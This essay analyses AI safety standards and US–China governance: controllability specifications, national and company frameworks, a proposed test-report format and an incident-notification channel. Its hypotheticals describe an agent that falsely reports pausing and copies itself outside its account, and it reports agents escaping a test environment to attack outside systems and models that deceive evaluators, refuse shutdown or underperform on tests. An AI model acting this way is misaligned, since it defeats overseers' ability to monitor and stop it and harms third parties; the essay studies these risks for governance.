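ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 does not appear to have a project specifically on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. None of the ten projects it agreed to ballot in 2024 was about them, and its 2025 business plan placed a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away. The IEEE's best-known AI standards concern ethics in system design. Two SC 42 projects come closer to loss of control. One is guidance on human oversight, which the committee agreed to ballot in April 2023,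 and the other is a published specification on controllability with a Chinese editor, Xiaoqi Cao.

### What the controllability specification means by control

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its cloud servers. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, offers a vocabulary for keeping that agent in check:

- Control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. An engineer who sees that the agent has rented 80 servers instead of 8, and cancels the extra ones, is exercising control.
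- A state is a stage or phase of the system's operation, such as running, paused or waiting for approval. A safe state neither has unwanted consequences nor leads to them or to loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one.
- A control point is a part of the interface where somebody can apply control, such as a pause button or the permission to rent servers.
- Transfer of control is a change of controller. When the night engineer takes over from the day engineer, she engages a set of control points and he releases them.

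The controller can be a person or another external agent, including software. Control counts as effective if it works as intended, uses the right control points and has acceptable side effects. Pausing the controlled agent halfway through a database update, for example, might damage the data.

An AI system is controllable under TS 8200 if it can show its state to the controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. This framework works well for a system that is honest but faulty, but badly for one that evades control, as the server agent shows.

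Suppose the agent reports that it has paused but keeps working. Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, a controller can learn a system's state by calling a function that returns its internal values, by receiving signals from it, or by watching its physical behaviour. The first two depend on information the system supplies about itself. The company would catch the deception only if it also had an independent record, such as the cloud provider's log of network traffic. TS 8200 allows for such a monitor because it separates the part that does the controlling from the part that does the AI work, but it does not prescribe how to observe the system's state.

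Now suppose the agent copies itself to a server outside the company's account before pausing. Under TS 8200, the copy would be in an "out of control state", in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. That definition does not cover a system that could obey but does not, and the definitions do not mention deception or resistance. They do list "system defection" among the causes of losing control, but it appears beside communication failures and shortages of resources, so it probably means a defect rather than desertion.

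Testing alone does not solve the problem. If an agent obeys all 300 stop instructions that engineers send it, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but only if it behaves the same way outside the test. The drafters also acknowledged that nobody can fully determine in advance what a deep learning model might output, so unidentified states can always exist. Since TS 8200 classes uncertain states as unsafe, a strict reader could conclude that an agent whose reports nobody can verify is never in a safe state. This would be a useful rule, though probably stricter than most companies would accept.

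The 2026 incident at OpenAI was mainly a failure of observation. More than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a test environment and coordinated on a makeshift message board, and many attacked outside systems. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that the developer did not detect any of this until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The agents might well have obeyed a stop instruction, but nobody knew that one was needed. *When AI Runs Itself* also points out that most frameworks for governing AI assume a human can observe, evaluate and intervene.

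### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has gone further than SC 42. It published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and by that December had 43 standards projects under way or planned to support it, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). Version 2.0 followed a year later because AI had advanced "beyond expectation". The new version listed loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, and added a principle on preventing loss of control over AI. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor, said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, according to People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About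 Them*, also saw growing Chinese concern over the abuse of open-source models.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). It names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, as well as models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Version 3.0 also calls for developers to check safety during training. But it is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to watch a training run.

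The fullest account of version 3.0 is a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*. TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write the framework, which sorts risks into five levels and discusses real cases of models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down. An appendix covers the whole life cycle of an AI agent. Each agent gets its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When the agent is retired, the operator revokes its credentials and removes any leftover processes. Removing those processes addresses a problem like the copied server agent, but an operator can only remove the ones it can find.

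China has begun to turn some of this into binding rules. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, head of the AI safety group Concordia AI, said Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently.

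Version 3.0 lists threats to ideological security and damage to cultural diversity alongside runaway AI, and it classifies supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. American delegates would probably not accept that last item in an international standard.

### Developers' own frameworks

In the United States, companies wrote the most detailed rules themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets out protocols for severe risks from powerful models and identifies Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. The company says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches such a level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked" capability levels in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). The strongest security applies to models that could fully automate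 the work of any Google team that improves AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

American AI companies do not agree on what to test. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, and chose to monitor for manipulation after release instead. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of critical capabilities.

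| | Early draft of TS 25568 | TC260's framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Access to CBRN information | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Capability levels for CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking, malware and phishing | Network security risks | Capability levels for cyberattacks |
| Deceptive models | Acting differently without supervision | Deceiving evaluators | Misalignment, in one domain with AI research |
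| Self-improvement | "Self-iteration" as a source of uncontrollable autonomy | Recursive self-improvement | Capability levels for AI research |
| Grading | None | Five risk levels | Critical and tracked capability levels |

The overlap is large, so a shared list of dangers would not be hard to write. Thresholds are a different matter, as a Chinese developer's policy shows. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of how it manages systemic risk, reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. It has three levels:

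- If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model (one that anybody can download), DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but remains behind the global frontier, DeepSeek must analyse it against safety red lines, add strict protections and give explicit approval. Before publishing the weights it must also test the model without safeguards and consider a staged release.
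- If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek's levels depend on what competitors have released, whereas Google DeepMind's depend on what the model can do. If another company published the weights of a model that could design a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall to the lowest level without becoming any less dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But two companies could both report that a model was within their own limits and mean different things.

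### The case for using standards

Peter Cihon made the early argument for using standards in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He pointed out that existing international bodies knew how to build agreement among experts and spread the result. They had, for example, brought cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Other institutions could then enforce the standards through contracts, laws and trade rules. But he noted that work at ISO mostly served market efficiency, work at the IEEE mostly served ethics, and the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from both. He wanted the laboratories to join the committees while developing their own standards.

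Much of this has held up. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, spread through contracts in both countries, roughly as Cihon expected. But his examples are mainly of companies that adopted a practice because customers or regulators wanted it. They provide little evidence about whether a state would accept a standard that slowed its own companies in a race with a rival.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint work in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and mechanisms for verifying that parties are doing what they claim are suitable areas for cooperation. Standards committees mostly write protocols, so this supports using them, but it also suggests what they should leave out. A procedure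 for recording a weapons test would raise none of these risks, while a joint library of questions about weapons would probably raise all three.

OpenAI called for international technical standards on frontier models in September 2026. It proposed common ways to measure capabilities and progress towards recursive self-improvement, rules on when a problem triggers immediate human review, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and the company stressed that it did not want a licensing system or mandatory checks before release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company wanted to develop the standards through the network of national AI safety institutes. That network has no Chinese member, so China would receive its standards only after others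 had finished writing them. SC 42 is slower and has less expertise in frontier models, but Chinese engineers would help draft its standards.

### Speed

SC 42 works slowly. ISO/IEC registered the proposal for TS 8200 on 11 August 2021 and published the specification on 10 April 2024, 32 months later. A developer releasing a major model every six months would release five in that time. ChatGPT came out while experts were still drafting TS 8200. TS 25568 is taking even longer. By contrast, TC260 published three versions of its framework in 24 months.

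The best way to keep standards from going out of date is to standardise the parts of AI safety that change slowly. TS 8200's account of handing control from one engineer to another is as useful for an AI agent in 2026 as it was for the systems of 2021, but it does not cover deception, which now looks like a serious gap. ISO can also update details without reopening a whole standard. ISO 4217, its currency standard, fixes the form of the codes, and a maintenance agency adds or removes individual ones. A list of dangerous capabilities to test for could work the same way, if the United States and China could agree on who maintains it.

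The reply works for terms, procedures and record-keeping, but not for a pass mark on a particular test, which could be out of date before the ballot closes. TS 8200's final ballot alone lasted eight weeks, according to the dates on the ISO/IEC draft.

### Secrecy

A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains much of what a builder would need to know. American experts would need an export licence to share some of this material with Huawei's engineers. Even a model's score can be sensitive, because a terrorist could use it to choose a model and a rival government could use it to judge how far a company has got.

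One partial solution is to publish the testing method but keep the questions private. Before the test, a developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. A trusted evaluator who later sees the questions can recompute the code to confirm that they haven't changed. Someone with the right knowledge still has to read the questions to judge whether they are any good.

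Shared standards are enough for many cyber tests, because developers can use practice networks that reveal little about real targets. Weapons tests are harder to standardize, because each government would probably insist that only its own evaluators read the questions. The two sides could then compare procedures without knowing whether their tests were equally difficult.

### Who takes part

Cihon noted in 2019 that the leading laboratories were absent, and the evidence since then is mixed. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke at the event beside SC 42's Singapore meeting, and Alibaba leads a project. But speaking on a panel is easier than spending three years drafting a standard, and OpenAI's proposal relies on government institutes. If the people who run dangerous-capability tests don't take part, a committee may write a document that laboratories can't use.

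Laboratories could submit a text to JTC 1 instead of sending people. They have already written frameworks, and JTC 1 can vote on a specification written elsewhere. This would bring their knowledge into the process, although Chinese delegates might not welcome a finished American text any more than Americans would welcome one from TC260.

The companies with the weakest practices are a bigger worry because they have the least to gain from writing a standard that would expose them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). DeepSeek has since published its risk policy, so public criticism may have some effect, but a law or a large customer would have to bring these companies into standards work.

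### Inspection

SC 42 can describe how a company should test a model, but it has no inspectors and cannot enter a data centre to see whether the company did so. Company safety frameworks have the same weakness. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the new capability levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

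Domestic law may supply the inspectors. In November 2026, experts convened by California's governor recommended independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, according to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026). These are proposals, but the governor has already signed a law on independent verification organisations. Chinese regulators can inspect a provider's training data and algorithms. If both countries used inspectors, a common standard could specify what they look for.

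Each inspector would still report to one government, and a Chinese official would have no independent evidence, like the seismic waves from a nuclear test, to check an American auditor's report on a closed model. Access is also unequal, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, while the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private. Chinese delegates therefore have a reason to ask for access that American companies have a reason to refuse.

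### Incentives

A voluntary standard cannot change the fact that each country does better by breaking a burdensome rule, whatever the other does. Google DeepMind said that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them. Both sides also mix safety concerns with competitive ones, so a committee that tried to agree on limits would soon be arguing about chips. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, combined his call for slower development with proposals to block chip sales to China and stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones. TC260's framework classes the loss of foreign supplies as a danger of AI.

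The usual reply, that companies and governments have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, is true of some risks. No company wants its agents to attack strangers, and no government wants terrorists to have a nerve agent, so each side would take some precautions whatever the other did. A standard can make those precautions cheaper and easier to recognise. It does much less where a precaution means giving up market share or military advantage, and delaying a frontier model probably means giving up both. Better drafting can do less about this objection than about the other four.

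### One candidate: a common test report

The most promising candidate is a common format for reporting dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could do something that would make a catastrophe more likely. The format would specify what a developer discloses and leave the tests to others. A model safety framework from METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, could help define the format's scope. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. This description fills the gap in TS 8200. A later version of the framework has sections on the qualifications and resources of testing teams, outside evaluators and the contents of model reports.

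A short version of the format might look like this.

| Field | What the developer enters | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, its tools, and whether safeguards were on | Everyone |
| Scenario | The misuse or failure that the test represents | Everyone, in general terms |
| Test material | Number of tasks and a cryptographic fingerprint | Everyone; only evaluators see the tasks |
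| Effort | Attempts per task, expert hours and any extra training | Everyone |
| Result | Score with its range, beside a human comparison | Evaluators; the public sees a broad band |
| Threshold | The limit set before the test, and what the developer did | Everyone |
| Tester | Who ran the test and what access they had | Everyone |

The entry on effort matters because a model's result depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A laboratory that lets it try once will usually report that it failed. The chance of at least one success is 40 per cent with ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 per cent with fifty. An attacker can keep trying, so a reported failure means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the model had. A developer who wants a low score can also get one by not trying very hard, and the entry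 would make that visible.

The slow pace of standards work should not be a serious obstacle to the format. None of its fields depends on a particular generation of models, so the questions would still make sense even if SC 42 took 32 months again. The list of scenarios would change faster, so it would need to be in a separate document that a maintenance agency could update. Governments may also find the format easier to accept than a test, since it does not specify which answers are harmful.

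It would also mostly solve the secrecy problem. Each report would be split between the public and evaluators, much as the seismic experts separated short measurements from full recordings. The split would work best for cyberattacks and loss of control. For biological and nuclear weapons, either government might decide that even a broad band reveals too much. The published report would then show only that a test took place, who ran it and what the developer decided.

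Participation is less certain. Large developers already hold most of the information, so filling in the form would take them little work, and a single format would take less work than a different one for each regulator. But the committee would need people who have run such tests to tell it which details matter. Two or three from each country might be enough for a document this short. A company that never tests for dangerous capabilities would have nothing to enter, but if a customer or a law required a report, an empty one would at least show that the company had not tested.

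The objection about inspection is stronger. The fingerprint could show that a developer had changed the questions afterwards, and a second laboratory could repeat the test on any model with published weights. Neither would reveal a bad result that a developer left out. For closed models, outsiders would have to trust the named tester, and a Chinese reader might not trust an American one. Reports in this format would therefore be useful evidence within each country, where regulators can demand the underlying records, but much weaker evidence between the two.

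The format has an advantage on incentives because it involves sharing information rather than accepting delay. Both governments want to know what models can do, and OpenAI has itself proposed common measurements. But shared reports could also loosen some limits. Under DeepSeek's policy, news that an American model had advanced the global frontier could move a Chinese model from the highest level to the middle one. A report would also only record a developer's decision to release a model that had crossed the developer's own threshold, not prevent it. Each country would need a law to require a particular safeguard at a particular score, and SC 42 could supply little more than the form for reporting that score.

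## What standards work could give the US–China government dialogue

A common form for reporting AI incidents is useful only if someone has agreed to receive the reports. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents, but they have not published a definition of an incident. Standards committees routinely write such definitions, but they work slowly, and heads of government rarely request work from them.

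### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a 2025 report from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest. *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article, found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese account.

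The delegations were poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Several Chinese ministries played a supporting role, including MIIT, which oversees CESI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the overall relationship, whereas the Americans wanted to manage particular risks.

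Chinese officials expected a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it did not take place. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

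When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opened with stability for businesses and consumers.

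US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of the new dialogue in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said it took place under the trade consultation mechanism, the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. Each government described both in its own published account, so these are the firmest commitments so far. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American fact sheet came out late on 25 September.

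In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. The leaders met again in Shenzhen during the APEC summit of 18–19 November. In the Chinese account of the meeting, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

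The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting comes from a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two presidents did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen with Vladimir Putin, but it dealt with nuclear risk, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

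United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue. There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place, so the only exchange on AI known to have happened that month is the one between the presidents.

### Two names for one subject

The governments' accounts of the September summit use different names for the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, so a lawyer could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" does not cover an ordinary AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network.

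The two governments could use the definition of an AI system in ISO/IEC 22989. China has adopted that definition, and NIST based its own partly on it. Each government could keep its preferred term and add that, for the purposes of the channel, the term means an AI system as the standard defines one.

Observers also expected the first talks to produce definitions of basic terms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought the delegates would try to define a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrower subjects, including terminology, safety evaluation and communication about incidents.

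Research on the two countries' policies gives some support to starting there. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, compares the risks named and the governance approaches proposed in more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents. The researchers read the documents in the original languages and coded them with an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the involvement of many stakeholders and the use of AI to improve safety.

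The comparison is a good guide to what the two sides are willing to discuss, but a weaker one to what they would agree on, because two documents can both call for reliable systems and still differ on what a system may generate. For example, Chinese and American lists of harms from generative AI differ over political content.

The policy proposals raise questions that a shared vocabulary cannot answer. Brookings wants the two sides to settle who attends, how to treat open-source models, whether China may use American models, and how the dialogue relates to chip export controls. Sandia's report also covers American engagement with Britain and Japan, which both hold leading posts in SC 42.

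### What would count as an incident

Berkowitz noted that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether such incidents would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

The answer depends on what the channel is for. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into outside websites. If agents did the same to sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was no deliberate attack. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the same worry about AI-enabled cyber incidents. A definition that serves this purpose would need four elements:

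- An AI system took the harmful action or gave a person substantial help with it.
- The reporting government did not order the action.
- The event has affected the other country, or could soon do so.
- The harm is serious enough to pass an agreed threshold.

An agent that escapes from a test in California and enters a Chinese power company's network meets all four criteria. A stolen model is a harder case to classify. If criminals copied a model with strong hacking skills, both countries would be at risk and both should want to know. But if Washington suspected that Beijing was behind the theft, it would be more likely to accuse Beijing than to notify it. A market crash would rarely qualify, because it could take investigators months to show that an AI system caused it.

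The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China, published a definition of an AI incident in 2024. It covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, property and the environment, as well as human rights violations. That breadth suits public statistics but would cause trouble in a US–China channel for reporting incidents. A Chinese official could report an American chatbot's answers about Chinese politics, and an American official could report Chinese censorship. The channel would work better if it left out harm from content.

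### A severity scale and a form

Nuclear regulators have used a common seven-level scale for accidents since 1990. A scale for this channel could have fewer levels. The levels and deadlines below are only illustrative.

| Level | What the AI system did | Notice to the other government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke its limits but stayed inside the developer's network | None |
| 2 | Reached outside systems, all in its own country | Only if the same system also runs in the other country |
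| 3 | Reached systems in the other country, or is likely to, without disrupting an essential service | Within 24 hours |
| 4 | Disrupted an essential service or a military network in the other country, or gave serious help with a weapon of mass harm | Within one hour |

The threshold involves a trade-off between missing serious events and sending too many notices. Suppose developers in both countries record 1,000 events a year and only five of them threaten the other side. A loose rule that catches all five, plus a tenth of the rest, would produce about 105 notices, of which fewer than one in 20 would matter. Officers would soon stop reading them carefully. A strict rule that catches four of the five and only 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 14 notices, but it would miss one serious event.

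The deadline cannot start when the event does, because the developer may not know about the event yet, as OpenAI did not in July. The victim's government may be the first to know, so the channel needs a form for questions as well as warnings. An officer in Beijing who sees an attack from an American address should be able to ask Washington whether it knows what the attack is.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notices, such as those of missile launches, in agreed formats. A format for AI incidents would need at least these entries:

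- a case number and the time in a common time zone
- the developer and version of the system, and whether it is still running
- network addresses, times and file fingerprints that the other side can compare with its own records
- a statement on whether any part of the government authorised the action
- what the sender has done to stop it, and what it wants the other side to do
- how sure the sender is of each entry

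Most of these could be codes or fixed choices, which would avoid translation problems. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so an American officer reading a message about AI *anquan* would otherwise have to guess whether it concerned an accident or an attack.

The entry on network addresses matters most for trust because the government that receives a notice can check it against the victim's logs. An agent that breaks into a foreign network leaves traces there, unlike a test in a company's data centre. Cross-border incidents are therefore easier to verify than almost anything else the two governments might discuss about AI.

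The other side could not tell from the logs who gave the order. A government could attack on purpose and then report an accident, and a well-designed form might make the lie more convincing. The other side would have to judge by what happened next. The explanation would be more believable if the attack stopped within the hour and the sender supplied details that only its developer could know, and less believable if similar accidents kept hitting the same kind of target.

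### Who could write it fastest

SC 42 has the most relevant experience, and its 2025 business plan already lists AI incident reporting among its new work. But it would probably be too slow for the channel. If it registered a separate project in January 2027 and took 32 months, as it did with the controllability specification, it would publish in September 2029, eight months after Trump's term ends. Its members would also be writing for companies in dozens of countries, while the two governments need a form for their own use.

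A government working group could in principle finish in weeks, since only two parties have to agree. It would need engineers as well as trade negotiators to avoid repeating the mismatch at Geneva. NIST and CESI are the obvious places to find the engineers, because both send people to SC 42 and some of those people have already debated definitions with each other.

Unofficial expert talks could start sooner still. CISS and its American partners have met regularly for years. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes a round in Dubai on 15–16 November 2025. More than 30 people took part, including Colin Kahl, a former senior US defence official. They discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, worked through scenarios, and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Developing a severity scale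 would require close to the same work. The participants also resemble Peter Haas's epistemic communities more than SC 42's delegates do, since they meet to influence policy and have no product to sell in the meeting.

These groups lack the authority to promise, for example, that an officer will answer a message at three in the morning, and their published summaries rarely show how much was agreed. The quickest route is probably for such a group to draft the definition and scale, and for officials to correct and approve them. Before approval, each side could separately grade the same 20 past incidents. If they gave 15 the same level, they would know which five to discuss and which descriptions to rewrite.

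SC 42 could then work on the part that companies need, such as how a developer records an incident and what it reports to its own government. A delay of two or three years in that work would do less damage, because the channel could already be operating.

### Whether summit diplomacy would politicise the committees

The French–Soviet agreement on colour television shows the risk of tying standards committees to summits. If Trump and Xi promised each other a text on AI incidents, American and Chinese delegates might be told to pass it as written. Other members would have a reason to resent it, and at SC 42's recent turnout, eight of them could block it.

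The current dialogue adds a particular danger because it is part of the trade talks, and a standards project included in that bargain would be easy to suspend. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new mechanism would first meet, China's foreign ministry referred the question to the "competent department", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), which suggests that diplomats are not running it. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicted more tension before the trade truce's January deadline.

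The two governments also mean different things by keeping politics out. On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and opposed excessive "securitisation" and "politicisation", according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Chinese officials commonly use these words to criticise American technology restrictions, so an American official who repeated them would seem to be giving up export controls.

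Leaving the committees alone also has a drawback, because without a government request like the one the seismologists had in 1976, SC 42's work is likely to stay marginal to what the two governments do. An incident channel depends on governments in any case, since only they can open it, staff it and answer the messages.

How much a mandate politicises a committee depends on what the governments ask for. They can cite ISO/IEC 22989 in their own agreement without involving SC 42. They can also ask ANSI and SAC to jointly propose a project on incident records, which would need votes from other countries like any other proposal. Neither step requires telling delegates how to vote on a draft. The governments should avoid giving the committee a finished bilateral text that it is expected to approve.

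Such a limited request might also suit the current American government. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but a voluntary record format is not regulation. On 20 November he told reporters that the two countries could establish safeguards together, but added that whoever wins in SI wins.

Another reason to eventually give part of the work to SC 42 is that it has kept meeting through two changes of American president, whereas the Geneva channel ended with the administration that opened it. If the incident channel lapses the same way in 2029, the officials who have to start again could still use a published format.
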